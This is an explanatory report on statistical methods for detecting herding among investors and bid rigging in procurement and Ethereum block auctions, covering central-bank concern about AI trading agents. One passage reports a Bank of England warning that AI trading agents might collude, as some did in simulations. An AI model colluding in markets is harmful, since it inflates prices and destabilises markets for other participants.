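Most estimates of herding have been low. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny studied 341 managers of US pension and other tax-exempt funds from 1985 to 1989 and found an average of 0.027, or about three extra managers per hundred on the same side of a trade. Two studies of mutual funds found 0.025 and 0.034. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that these figures reveal much about copying, because managers seldom learn about rivals' holdings soon enough to copy them stock by stock. They think the low values mainly rule out spurious herding, which is surprising because managers would be expected to react to the same forecasts and earnings reports.

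One possible reason is that the measure subtracts the usual share of buyers. If a rise in interest rates leads most managers to sell, so that only 30% of those trading each stock are buyers, then p and p̄ both fall to 0.30 and the measure stays near zero. It would also stay near zero if they sold because they were copying one another. The measure also counts all managers equally, however much they trade, and it can't show whether the same managers herd from one quarter to the next.

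Herding was stronger in the shares of small companies. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny suggested that managers pay more attention to one another when there is less public information. But managers are also more likely to read the same reports when few exist.

Later price changes offer a further clue. Russ Wermers found that the stocks mutual funds bought as a herd did better over the next six months than those they sold as a herd. This counts against blind copying, because one would then expect prices to fall back. It doesn't rule out copying a fund that has useful information, because that would also lead to lasting gains.

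### Measuring how far returns spread

Many researchers have only prices, not individual trades. They often use a test that Chang, Cheng and Khorana proposed in 2000, based on the cross-sectional absolute deviation, or CSAD. This is the average distance between each stock's return, Rᵢ, and the market's return, Rₘ:

CSAD = (1/N) Σ |Rᵢ − Rₘ|

The reasoning, which Wang and Hudson (2022), in *Better Ways to Test for Herding*, set out and then criticise, begins with a standard model of share prices. Each stock has a beta, the amount it moves when the market moves by 1%. Suppose half of all stocks have a beta of 0.5 and half a beta of 1.5. If the market rises 2%, they rise 1% and 3%, and CSAD is 1%. If the market rises 4%, CSAD is 2%. The spread should therefore grow in proportion to the size of the market's movement. If investors stop distinguishing between stocks and simply follow the market on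 dramatic days, the spread should grow more slowly. Researchers test for this with a regression:

CSAD = α + γ₁Rₘ + γ₂|Rₘ| + γ₃Rₘ² + ε

They interpret a significantly negative γ₃ as herding.

But news can also produce a negative γ₃. Suppose the central bank unexpectedly cuts interest rates, which helps all companies more evenly than ordinary news does. The market rises 4%, with half the stocks up 2.8% and half up 5.2%, so CSAD is 1.2% instead of 2%. On another day there is no announcement, but investors abandon their own research and copy one another in buying every stock, which produces the same returns. If CSAD is zero on days when the market doesn't move, 1% when it moves by 2% and 1.2% when it moves by 4%, then γ₃ is −0.1, whether the 4% rise came from the rate cut or from the copying.

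The test can also miss herding. Wang and Hudson point out that individual stocks still move when the market is flat, so CSAD is well above zero on quiet days. These separate movements matter less when the market moves sharply. As a result, the graph of CSAD curves upwards even without herding, which pushes γ₃ towards a positive value and can hide real herding. Their alternative tests found herding in many major markets where the standard test rejected it on the same data.

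Their remedies may overcorrect, though. One removes the constant α, which forces the fitted curve through zero. If CSAD were 1% whether the market moved by 1%, 2% or 3%, it would show no sign of a slowdown on days with large market moves. Yet the best-fitting curve through zero would rise steeply and then bend down, with a γ₃ of about −0.26. All the alternatives also use returns alone, so none can separate copying from reactions to news.

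### Trying to subtract the news

Some researchers try to split CSAD into a fundamental and a non-fundamental part. They regress it on returns they believe reflect public information, such as the market's return and the difference in returns between small and large companies. They then test each part for herding, which they treat as spurious in the explained part and intentional in the remainder.

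In the example, CSAD was 0.8 points lower than the betas predicted. If the chosen factors account for 0.5 points, the remaining 0.3 could reflect copying or a reaction to news that the factors don't capture, such as a warning about one supplier. The explained 0.5 points can also include copying. When investors copy one another in buying shares of small companies, those companies' returns rise, and the regression attributes the effect to a fundamental factor. Bikhchandani and Sharma make the underlying objection that it is difficult to say what counts as a fundamental and often difficult to measure it.

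Kim and Park (2017), in *A Dynamic Measure of Intentional Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, tried to control for news more directly. They counted economic stories from Dow Jones and the *Wall Street Journal*, then estimated how closely US stocks moved with two market indices after controlling for that count. They treated the remaining co-movement as intentional herding.

A count of stories is a rough measure of news. A hundred stories about a hundred companies count the same as a hundred stories about one interest-rate decision, although only the decision gives every investor a reason to act at once. The correlation between the daily number of stories and the size of the market's move was about 0.2, so the count explained about 4% of the variation. The correlation rose above 0.5 on days when the market moved by more than 3%. Kim and Park found that intentional herding, as they measure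 it, affected volatility most in turbulent periods such as the downgrade of US government debt, although the downgrade was itself public news.

### Cipriani and Guarino's model of informed traders

In *Estimating a structural model of herd behavior in financial markets* (2014), Cipriani and Guarino specified what each kind of trader knows and estimated how often an informed trader would act against her own information. This differs from tests that subtract the effect of news from a statistic. They explain the model on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog.

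At the start of each day, an event may change the value of a stock. If it does, some traders receive private information about the new value. The information may be wrong, but these traders know that an event has occurred. Everyone else trades for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. If there is no event, all trading is for such reasons.

Herding can arise in this model even though prices adjust, because informed traders know something that the market maker, who sets the price, does not. In an invented market, an event happens on 20% of days and is equally likely to raise or lower a stock's value by 1. On those days, half the traders have private signals about the direction of the change, which are right 60% of the time. The other half buy or sell at random, as everyone does on days without an event. After three sales in a row, the market maker still thinks it about 80% likely that nothing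 has happened, and lowers the price by only 0.06. An informed trader knows that there was an event, so she infers more from the three sales. Even if her own signal indicates a rise, she estimates that the value has fallen by about 0.10, which is more than the price has fallen, so she sells.

In Cipriani and Guarino's model, many traders who sell because each has privately received bad news are clustering, while a trader who sells despite having good news is herding. They estimated the model from the sequence of buys and sells, then used it to calculate how many informed traders would have ignored their own information at each point in the day.

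They applied the method to 1995 transaction data for Ashland Inc., a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. On average, 2% of traders were herd buyers and 4% were herd sellers. Some herded in the wrong direction. Herd buyers made up 1% of traders on days when the stock's value had fallen, and herd sellers made up 2% on days when it had risen. Because herding traders don't reveal what they know, the price was on average 4% further from fundamental value than it would have been without herding.

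These estimates depend heavily on the model, because nobody observed the traders' signals. The model assumes that events happen before trading starts and that uninformed traders don't act together. If a news agency reported a lawsuit at noon and several funds sold before the price had fully adjusted, the model could attribute their sales to private bad news and classify later sellers as a herd. Sales by several pension funds that needed cash on the same afternoon would cause a similar error. The model also estimates the fundamental value, so that value can't serve as an independent check. In laboratory experiments where people or language models value shares, the experimenter hands out the signals and can see who ignores them.

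The work improves on the earlier measures because it states the conditions a run of sales must meet to count as herding. But it covers one company in one year, and the rates might be quite different in a market where programs do most of the trading.

### August 2007: losses without copying or news

In the week of August 6, 2007, many quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose shares, lost large sums at the same time. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) attributes the losses to correlated deleveraging, in which the funds sold assets at the same time to reduce their debts. It relies on a study by Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who had to infer the funds' holdings because they had no access to them.

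Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that buys stocks that have recently done badly and bets against those that have done well. It lost money for three straight days and recovered most of it on the fourth. They inferred that many real funds held similar positions and that at least one large fund sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash, which moved prices against the others and forced them to sell too. The quick recovery supports this explanation, since bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect. But they couldn't tell from the simulation who sold first or why.

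Borrowing explains how such losses spread. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $700 million and buys $800 million of shares. Another fund's sales then push the price of those shares down by 5%, which cuts the first fund's holding to $760 million and its own money to $60 million. To get back to holding eight times its own money, it has to sell $280 million of shares, which pushes the price down again. Its manager can do this without any news about the companies and without knowing that the other fund exists.

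The measure that counts buyers and sellers would record this as herding, because the funds sold the same stocks in the same quarter. The funds had chosen similar positions, probably because they used similar data and methods. When one fund sold, prices fell, which led other funds to sell. This wasn't coordination, because the funds had no joint plan, and they were neither copying each other nor reacting to outside news.

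Something similar may have happened in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds with large debts pursuing similar strategies in the government bonds of several countries. It attributes part of a rise in French borrowing costs to funds reducing their debts. This attribution is based on market intelligence (information gathered from people in the market), not a statistical test of prices.

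### Are portfolios becoming more alike because of AI?

Funds that use similar AI models might hold similar positions more often. Meng and Chen measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two portfolios hold the same stocks in the same proportions and 0 when they have no stocks in common. They report that the average similarity between institutional portfolios rose by about 42% between 2013 and 2024, from 0.21 to 0.30. It rose by 58% among institutions that had adopted AI and by 19% among the others.

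These figures come from synthetic portfolios, which Meng and Chen simulated to match statistical properties of the holdings that large US investment managers report to regulators. They then varied AI adoption in the simulation. This can show what their theory implies, but it can't establish that AI made real portfolios more alike. The Straits Times' *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* presented the result as a finding from nearly one million actual holdings, perhaps based on another version of the work.

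Even with real holdings, a rise in similarity would be hard to interpret. Suppose one fund has half its money in company X and half in Y, while another has half in X and half in Z. Their similarity is 0.5. If X's share price triples and the others don't change, X makes up 75% of each portfolio and the similarity rises to 0.9, although neither fund has traded. The success of a few very large companies could have a comparable effect across a whole market.

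Meng and Chen's theory distinguishes shared news from shared models. Each AI investor's signal combines a real pattern in the market, an error common to all AI systems and an error of its own. The common error represents similar training data and methods, and a parameter ρ sets its weight. If all three sources have a variance of 1 and ρ is 0, two investors' signals have a correlation of 0.5. Raising ρ to 0.6 increases the correlation to 0.68. Leaving ρ at 0 and raising the variance of the real pattern to about 2.1, as might happen in a year of dramatic news, has the same effect. An analyst who saw only the correlation could not tell whether ρ or the variance had changed.

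Comparing AI adopters with other institutions would help if news affected both groups equally, but adopters may have preferred the same kinds of data and stocks before they adopted AI. Meng and Chen identify adopters mainly from the institutions' own disclosures, and the 50 largest institutions now all mention AI in their filings. The growth of index funds and the spread of similar risk models could also have made portfolios more alike.

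Meng and Chen propose better designs. One uses changes in the price of cloud computing, which affect how much it costs to adopt AI but should not otherwise affect portfolios. Another compares funds that already based trades on text with funds that didn't, before and after the release of new language models. They describe the results they would expect but give no estimates, and they acknowledge that they have not established causation.

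Either design could show that AI adoption makes portfolios more alike without showing that shared models are responsible. AI might help every fund notice the same real news. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask whether funds that use the same model make the same mistakes, and whether their trades become less alike when that model is unavailable but the news is still available.

### The Bank of England and agents that respond alike

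In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time but was watching for herding (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). She wrote that the Bank was working on simulations to understand how trading agents might worsen a crisis by acting alike.

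In her June 30 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could increase volatility if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. This concern is about common reactions. She added that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though that could change quickly. In November, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported a broader warning from Hall that trading agents might also collude, as some AI traders have learned to do in simulations. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee considered both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions.

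In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated financial market in which agents built on language models manage portfolios. The project is still under way, and the researchers plan to compare these agents with ones that follow fixed rules, look for what drives correlated behaviour, and test whether that behaviour amplifies stress.

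In a simulation, central banks can give every agent the same news and change only the model, or keep the model and change the news, which they can't do with trading records. The results will apply to real markets only if firms use similar agents in similar ways. To check this, an authority would need to know which models the firms use. Some safeguards could stop a wave of selling whether the agents were copying one another or reacting to the same headline. For example, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide limits on trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse, similar to the circuit breakers that exchanges already use.

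## Bid records: correlation that remains after costs are accounted for

Sealed bids for public contracts give an investigator much more information than trading records do. A road agency invites offers for a job, opens them together and pays the lowest bidder the price it asked. It records every bidder's name and price, and it does this hundreds of times with many of the same firms. The investigator can also observe much of what drives an honest bid. Crews and materials cost more to send a long way, and a firm with a full order book has less reason to want another job. Often the agency's engineers have also estimated what the work should cost.

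Sealed bidding also matters because a builder can't react to a price it hasn't seen, whereas a petrol station that matches its rival's posted price may only be competing. The builder can only guess at a rival's bid from what everyone in the trade knows, such as how far each rival is from the site. Once an analyst has accounted for that knowledge, honest bids should be uncorrelated. If some correlation remains, either the firms belong to a bidding ring or the analyst has missed something about their costs.

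Some bidding rings are easy to spot. In the 1950s and 1960s, suppliers of road asphalt submitted identical bids to Oklahoma's highway department, and from 1957 the price stayed at 10.25 cents a gallon. As Harrington recounts, the same suppliers were winning contracts in other states at an average of 6 cents. Delivery within Oklahoma cost at most 2.48 cents, so any of them could have bid 10.24 cents, won more work and kept at least 7.76 cents after freight, which is more than the average price they accepted elsewhere. A shared cost of asphalt doesn't explain why none of them did.

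### Comparing suspects with other bidders

Most rings vary their bids, so the evidence has to come from how the bids relate to costs. Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, studied 116 New York State highway auctions held between 1979 and 1985. They knew which firms to suspect because a court had already convicted one of rigging bids on a Long Island road, and four others were identified in the case as conspirators but not charged.

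Porter and Zona first estimated how bids responded to costs in each group. Among the other firms, bids varied with a firm's capacity and how much of it was in use. The five suspects' bids had no significant relation to how busy those firms were. This could have an innocent cause, such as the suspects being larger firms that could easily hire extra crews.

Their second test avoids that problem by looking at the order of the bids within each group. Suppose costs give three firms weights of 4, 2 and 1, so the first has a 4 in 7 chance of bidding lowest. When it does, the second firm should still bid below the third two times out of three, because the costs that decide who wins should also decide who comes second. In a ring, the firms that have agreed to lose only need to bid higher than the chosen winner, so the order of their bids may not reflect their costs. Porter and Zona estimated the effect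 of costs once from the lowest bids and once from the higher ones. The two estimates were consistent for the other firms but not for the suspects. Most jobs had drawn bids from several ring members, one of them serious and the rest phony higher offers.

They later found a related pattern in contracts to supply milk to schools around Cincinnati, where two of three accused dairies had confessed. Dairies outside the ring bid higher for more distant schools, as one would expect. According to Harrington, two of the accused bid lower for more distant schools, which would make sense if they colluded nearby and competed farther away.

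These results are convincing, but they depended on more than the bids. The researchers knew whom to suspect from a conviction or a confession, and they used firms outside the ring as a benchmark for honest bidding. That benchmark doesn't exist if every firm in the market has joined the ring.

### Bajari and Ye's two tests

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, developed a way to look for suspicious pairs of firms without first singling out suspects. They applied it to seal coating, a cheap way to extend a road's life by spreading oil and crushed rock over it. Their data cover Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998, and the tests use 138 contracts that had an engineer's estimate available.

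They first used a regression to predict each bid as a share of the engineer's estimate. The predictors are the firm's distance from the job, how much of its capacity is in use, how much of its past work was in the same state as the job, the distance of its nearest rival, and the free capacity of its least busy rival. Each contract and each of the 11 largest firms also gets its own constant. The estimated effects look sensible, since firms bid more for distant jobs, and a fully booked firm bid higher than an idle one by about 17% of the engineer's estimate.

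The first test is for conditional independence. Bajari and Ye took the residual of each bid, the part that the regression did not predict, and correlated the residuals of each pair of firms across the contracts on which both had bid. If r is the correlation and n the number of contracts, the test statistic is:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(n − 3)

For honest pairs, the z computed from the correlation between the two firms' residuals should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Firms 2 and 4 both bid on 67 contracts, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.52, which gives a z of −4.66. When one bid higher than expected, the other tended to bid lower. Firms that took turns covering for each other would produce this pattern.

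The second test is for exchangeability, meaning that firms respond to costs in the same way. If 50 extra miles add 2% to one firm's bid, they should add about 2% to another's, and swapping two firms' distances and workloads should swap their bids. A firm that has agreed to lose has no reason to adjust its bid this way. Bajari and Ye tested for exchangeability by comparing the regression's fit when two firms must share the same coefficients with its fit when each has its own.

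Both tests depend on a model of honest bidding that makes strong assumptions. In the model, each firm knows its own cost for the job but not its rivals', though it knows how likely they are to have high or low costs. Apart from the factors that everyone can see, one firm's cost carries no information about another's. Each firm chooses the bid with the highest expected profit, regardless of risk. The analyst must also have recorded every cost factor that the firms know about one another. Honest firms could easily break these conditions. For example, if nobody knew how badly a road had cracked and two bidders relied on the same survey, any mistake in the survey would affect both bids.

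Of the 23 pairs that had met on at least four contracts, four failed the independence test, where about one would be expected to fail by chance. A fifth pair, firms 2 and 5, failed the exchangeability test. Three of these five pairs rarely met, so Bajari and Ye focused on firm 2's dealings with firms 4 and 5. Firm 2's owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s, and firm 5's owner had paid a fine for rigging bids with firm 2.

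Yet Bajari and Ye concluded that honest competition was the better explanation. They asked two experts, who had more than 50 years in the trade between them, what profit margins were normal. Either cartel would have implied margins much higher than the experts found plausible, and with this included, Bajari and Ye put the probability of competition close to 1. They had found two suspicious pairs from the bids, but needed outside knowledge of margins to choose between the explanations.

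Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, ran the same tests on 413 bidders for highway contracts in California and found that 15 failed at least one. Four remained when they also required suspects to bid often on the same contracts, as ring members would to provide cover. Aryal and Gabrielli were not trying to prove that these firms had colluded, and they describe detection from bids alone as "perilous".

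### How honest bidders can fail

Suppose two builders buy their asphalt from the same plant and a third buys from another supplier. The first two builders' bids each equal a shared cost with a variance of 4 plus separate noise with a variance of 1. The analyst doesn't know what the plant charged and relies on a published price index that equals the true cost plus an error with a variance of 1.

The best prediction rises by 0.8 for each one-unit rise in the index, because the true cost accounts for 4 of the index's total variance of 5. This leaves part of the shared cost, with a variance of 0.8, unexplained in both bids. Each residual therefore has a variance of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, and the correlation between the residuals is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The builders haven't colluded. The correlation remains because the analyst controlled for the right cost but measured it imperfectly.

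Collecting more bids makes the false alarm more likely. A correlation of 0.44 gives a z of about 2.5 with 30 contracts, beyond the limit of 1.96, and about 4.7 with 100 contracts. Measuring the cost better helps. If the error in the index had a variance of 0.25, the correlation would fall to 0.19. Even then, an honest pair would fail the test about half the time after bidding on the same 106 contracts, and more often with more contracts.

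Bajari and Ye had a false alarm of this kind. Their first regression left out how much work each firm had done in the state, and many pairs of firms failed the tests. When they described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately pointed out that it helps to know a state's regulations, so Bajari and Ye added the variable. The contractors could not suggest any missing cost that would explain the behaviour of firm 2 with firms 4 and 5. This makes a missing cost less likely, but the contractors may have overlooked one.

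The sign of a correlation also helps distinguish cover bidding from an overlooked shared cost. The shared cost pushes two firms' residuals in the same direction, whereas cover bidding tends to push them in opposite directions. Bajari and Ye could not think of a hidden cost that would move the residuals of firms 2 and 4 in opposite directions.

However, the regression itself can produce negative correlations without coordination. Giving each contract its own constant removes any cost that affects all its bidders equally, but it also forces the residuals on each contract to add up to zero. If one bid is above the contract's average, the others must on balance be below it. If honest bidders' unexplained costs vary equally, each pair's residuals will have a correlation of −0.5 with three bidders and −0.2 with six. The seal-coating contracts attracted a little over three bids on average, so this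 effect could account for part of the −0.52 correlation between firms 2 and 4. It doesn't affect every pair so strongly, since firms 2 and 5 had a correlation of only −0.15 over 76 contracts. An analyst could allow for this effect by simulating honest bids, running them through the same regression, and comparing the real correlations with the simulated ones instead of with zero.

Weak dependence is hard to detect without many auctions. If two builders' residuals had a correlation of 0.053, like those of the bidding agents that Xu and colleagues studied, the builders would have to bid on the same 1,370 or so contracts before the test statistic reached 1.96. Automated auctions can supply that many rounds, but in some of them, such as those on the Ethereum blockchain, honest bidders' bids are already strongly correlated.

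### The Ticino cartel

Bajari and Ye also warned that a clever cartel could pass both tests. If every firm in a market works out its honest bid and then submits 1.1 times that amount, the correlations between residuals don't change, and the firms still respond alike to costs. Honest firms would submit the same bids if all their costs were 10% higher, so anyone who doesn't know the true level of costs can't tell the two cases apart. In 2003, Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had deliberately passed the tests.

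From January 1999 to March 2005, a cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged virtually every contract. The firms signed a thirteen-article agreement and met every week to decide who would win. Cartel members controlled the asphalt plants, so a firm that broke the rules risked losing its supply. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) applied Bajari and Ye's tests to 183 tenders from the cartel years and 40 from the year that followed.

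The agreement was well suited to passing the tests. Each firm had to calculate its own bid in full, and the members then adjusted the bids together so that the chosen firm would win. The losers had to avoid identical amounts and be able to justify their cover bids item by item. Work went largely to firms with few current contracts and, especially for smaller jobs, to nearby firms, and an analyst would use the same factors, workload and distance, to predict honest bids.

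Imhof and colleagues confirmed that costs largely determined who won. They trained algorithms to tell the lowest bid in each tender from the second lowest. Algorithms that used distance and workload were right about 70% of the time. Those that used only the history of who had won and who had provided cover were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

The tests mostly passed the cartel:

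| Test | Pairs that failed in the cartel years | Pairs that failed in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 17 of 103 (17%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 (33%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

All 103 pairs in the first column were colluding. According to the pair-by-pair results, 56 passed both tests, 43 failed one and 4 failed both. The paper's summary table appears to swap the 56 and the 43. After a correction for multiple testing, the number that failed independence drops to 2 and the number that failed exchangeability drops to 18.

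The independence test did slightly better than chance, with 17 of the 103 pairs failing when about 5 would fail by chance. But 16 of those failures came from negative correlations, and here too the regression gave each contract its own constant, which may have produced some of the correlations arithmetically. The exchangeability test did worse. A larger share of pairs failed it in the year after the cartel ended (54%) than while the cartel was operating, so an authority that trusted this test would have been more suspicious of the competitive period. However, the 54% is not very reliable, because most of the later pairs had met on fewer than ten contracts.

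Imhof and colleagues compared bids from before and after the cartel's collapse, adjusting for distance, workload and the identity of the firm, and estimated that the cartel had raised prices by at least 45%. Some of their estimates were nearly twice that. The cartel's contracts in these data were worth 248 million Swiss francs, so an overcharge of 45% comes to about 77 million. When they split the cartel years into two periods and compared them, they found no significant difference, which suggests that the method does not produce false price rises. The estimate could still be too high if the firms undercut one another unusually hard in the first year after the cartel.

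An analyst who had only the 183 rigged tenders could not have made this comparison, and the engineers' estimates would not have helped much. During the cartel, the lowest bids were close to the estimates or above them, and afterwards they fell to about 30 percentage points below. The engineers had probably based their estimates on earlier bids, which the cartel had already inflated. Dividing each bid by the engineer's estimate, as Bajari and Ye did, would therefore have removed much of the overcharge from the data.

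### Screens that need less information about costs

Authorities often don't have data on each firm's costs, and asking for it could alert a cartel. Some screens therefore use only the bids. The simplest measures how far apart the bids are. Suppose four honest firms bid 90, 95, 102 and 113, in thousands of francs. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 10%. A ring might bid 140, 147, 148 and 149, which gives 2.8%. The ring's losers don't need to work out a competitive price, so they may choose figures a safe distance above the winner's.

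The two sets of bids are also spaced differently. In the ring's tender, the winner is 7 below the next bid, while the losing bids are only 1 apart. In the honest tender, the smallest gap is between the two lowest bids. A screen can also check for this difference.

Neither pattern requires an agreement. Honest bids will be close together if most of the cost is asphalt that every firm buys at the same price, or if the firms use the same estimating software. An analyst using a variance screen therefore needs to know how much honest bids usually differ in that market. The screen is most useful when the spread changes suddenly but the way firms estimate their costs stays the same.

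Imhof and colleagues think screens of this kind would probably have exposed the Ticino cartel, although Bajari and Ye's tests did not. The cartel arranged its bids in roughly the order that costs would predict, but that does not make the gaps between them look competitive. Switzerland's competition commission has used such screens. In 2013 it opened an investigation into road builders in the See-Gaster region, essentially because of a statistical analysis of bids, and in 2016 it sanctioned eight firms.

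Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner developed a screen that relies on firms' incentives instead of a typical spread of bids. In Japanese procurement auctions, they noticed that very few losing bids were just above the winning one. This is odd if the winners were trying to maximize profit. Suppose a firm that bids 100 wins 40% of the time, and that it would still win 39% of the time if it bid 102, because rivals rarely bid in between. If the job costs the firm 90, the higher bid raises its expected profit from 4 to 4.68. The higher bid yields more expected profit whenever the job costs more than 22.

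The only assumption the analyst needs to make about costs is therefore that the firm isn't making an enormous margin. Costs may also be related across firms, which Bajari and Ye's independence test allows only if the analyst has recorded the reason. The main assumption is that bidders know fairly well how their chances change with their price. A newcomer that underestimates how high its rivals will bid could leave the same gap by mistake, but it would be surprising if experienced firms did so for years. In a ring, the gap is easy to explain because the losers want to be sure that they lose.

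Contracts can rotate among firms without collusion, because a firm that has just won a large job has less spare capacity and bids higher for the next one. To distinguish this from collusive rotation, the same four economists also looked at contracts that firms won or lost by a very small margin. When two competing bids are almost equal, either firm should be about equally likely to have the lower one, however busy it is. Suppose the less busy firm won 130 of 200 such contracts, more than four standard errors above the 100 or so expected from honest bidding. That would suggest that the firms had decided whose turn it was.

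This comparison requires information about workloads or past wins, but the analyst doesn't need to know how they affect costs. It assumes that competing firms cannot predict which of two nearly equal bids will be lower. It also requires many close contests, and there will be few if the members of a ring bid well above their chosen winner.

The ring that multiplies every honest bid by 1.1 would pass all these screens. The relative distances between bids stay the same, no gap appears above the winner, and close contests remain as unpredictable as before. To catch it, an authority would need to know what the work should cost, from a source the ring has not influenced.

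### Machine learning in Japan, Switzerland and Italy

An algorithm can learn which combinations of screens best distinguish known cartels from honest bidders. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, did this with groups of three firms that had bid against one another at least three times. They calculated the spread and shape of each group's bids in every tender, then summarised the results across tenders. The algorithms correctly classified 92–95% of groups in Okinawa, Japan, 87–91% in Switzerland and 85–90% in Italy.

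Because Imhof and Wallimann trained and tested the algorithms separately in each country, using three-quarters of the groups for training and the rest for testing, these figures don't show that a screen trained in one country works in another. The screens' usual values differed greatly between countries, so an algorithm trained on bids from Okinawa could easily misjudge Swiss ones. But bids were closer together under collusion in all three countries, even in Italy, where the agencies chose winners by reference to the average bid instead of taking the lowest. Imhof and Wallimann suggest investigating when the spread of bids in a market falls to half its usual level. An authority can do this only if it knows what the spread was when firms in that market were competing.

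The accuracy within each country may also be somewhat overstated. Groups overlap, so the algorithm could be trained on firms A, B and C and then tested on A, B and D, with many of the same bids. Detecting a cartel absent from the training data would be harder. The training examples also come from cartels that authorities had already uncovered, and undetected cartels may bid differently.

Fixed thresholds have performed poorly even within Switzerland. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020) examined a method that used two screens with preset cut-offs and had worked fairly well on the Ticino cartel. They added simulated honest bids to the Ticino tenders to represent outsiders competing against the ring. With three outsiders in each tender, the method was no more accurate overall than a coin toss and detected only 15% of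 the rigged tenders.

Real tenders from See-Gaster and the canton of Graubünden gave a similar result. Where outsiders had bid against the ring, the fixed thresholds caught only 8–14% of rigged tenders. They did little better where every bidder belonged to the ring, so the thresholds themselves were also poorly suited to these markets.

Wallimann and colleagues got better results by calculating the screens for every possible set of three or four bids within a tender. Some of these sets contain only ring members, so the outsiders' bids don't hide the pattern. Combined with machine learning, this method correctly classified 67–84% of tenders in the samples that included outsiders. Accuracy fell as the proportion of honest bids rose, perhaps partly because the rings bid more competitively when they expected outsiders.

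Imhof and Wallimann also used equal numbers of colluding and competing groups, whereas real cartels are probably rare. If only 2% of groups were colluding, a method that correctly classified 90% of both kinds would still be wrong about roughly five in six of the groups it flagged. Such a method may be good enough for deciding where to look first, since the authority can check the flagged firms for an innocent reason, such as a shared supplier, before it opens an investigation.

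## A live auction: how strongly honest bidders already move together

Two bidders can cost a seller money even if each one's bids look normal. Suppose each bids between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the seller receives the higher bid. If they bid independently, the chance that both bids fall below x is x², so the higher bid averages 2/3. If they always bid the same amount, it averages only 1/2, and the seller loses a quarter of the revenue. Each bidder's bids have the same distribution in both cases, so a test of one bidder's history can't detect the link.

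Taking turns has the opposite effect. If one bidder offers 1 − x whenever the other offers x, the higher bid averages 3/4. Road builders who rotate contracts can still profit, but only because they also raise the winning price.

Moving together can reduce the bidders' own profit. Xu and colleagues describe two bidders who each value the prize at 1 and face an outsider who always offers 0.9. Matching their bids lowers the seller's revenue slightly, from 0.910 to 0.905, but it also cuts the pair's combined profit from 0.0093 to 0.0050 because they beat the outsider less often. In simulations where the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably, the pair did gain.

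To detect this kind of dependence, an investigator has to compare bidders with one another and know how closely honest bidders already move together. Xu and colleagues measured this on Ethereum, a blockchain whose auctions leave unusually complete public records. Their main data cover 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 bidders.

### How builders bid for a block

Ethereum is a public ledger of payments and trades. Every 12 seconds, its software randomly picks a participant, called the proposer, to add the next batch of transactions, called a block. Choosing and ordering the transactions can be worth a lot of money because, for example, a trader who gets in first can buy a token where it is cheap before the price adjusts. Most proposers leave this work to specialists called builders, who bid for the right to assemble the block. Over 92.5% of blocks were sold this way in December 2025, according to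 *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Builders collect transactions from a public waiting list and from private channels. Many of the private transactions come from searchers, who run programs that look for profitable trades and pay builders to include them. Each builder assembles a block and offers the proposer part of what its transactions pay. An intermediary called a relay checks the blocks and passes on the highest bid, and the winner pays what it bid. Relays publish the bids under lasting identities, so a researcher can follow the same bidder through thousands of auctions.

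These bidders can see the leading bid after a short delay and bid again, unlike road builders who submit sealed bids. Pahari and Canidio (2025), in *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*, counted an average of 539 submissions per auction at one relay.

Honest bids in such a market can move together for several reasons. *Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions* (Wu, Thiery and colleagues, 2023) models a builder's block as worth the public transactions, which everyone can use, plus whatever private bundles the builder receives. Searchers typically send the same bundle to several builders. Some builders in the model also adapt to the leading bid, which makes their bids strategically interdependent without any agreement. If the leader offers 50 and an adaptive builder's block is worth 70, the builder offers slightly more than 50 and follows the leader upwards until it reaches its limit.

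Pahari and Canidio measured how much the builders' blocks overlap. Of 5,576 transactions that eventually reached the ledger, 4,124 were public, 810 were private but appeared in several builders' blocks, and 642 appeared in only one builder's blocks. But the exclusive transactions paid between 77% and 84% of the fees, so shared transactions explain less of the bidding than one would expect from their number. The study may overstate exclusivity, because it covers eight minutes in December 2024 and one relay, which received about 28% of the blocks builders submitted in those auctions. A transaction that looked exclusive could have been in a rival's block at another relay.

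### What more data does and doesn't change

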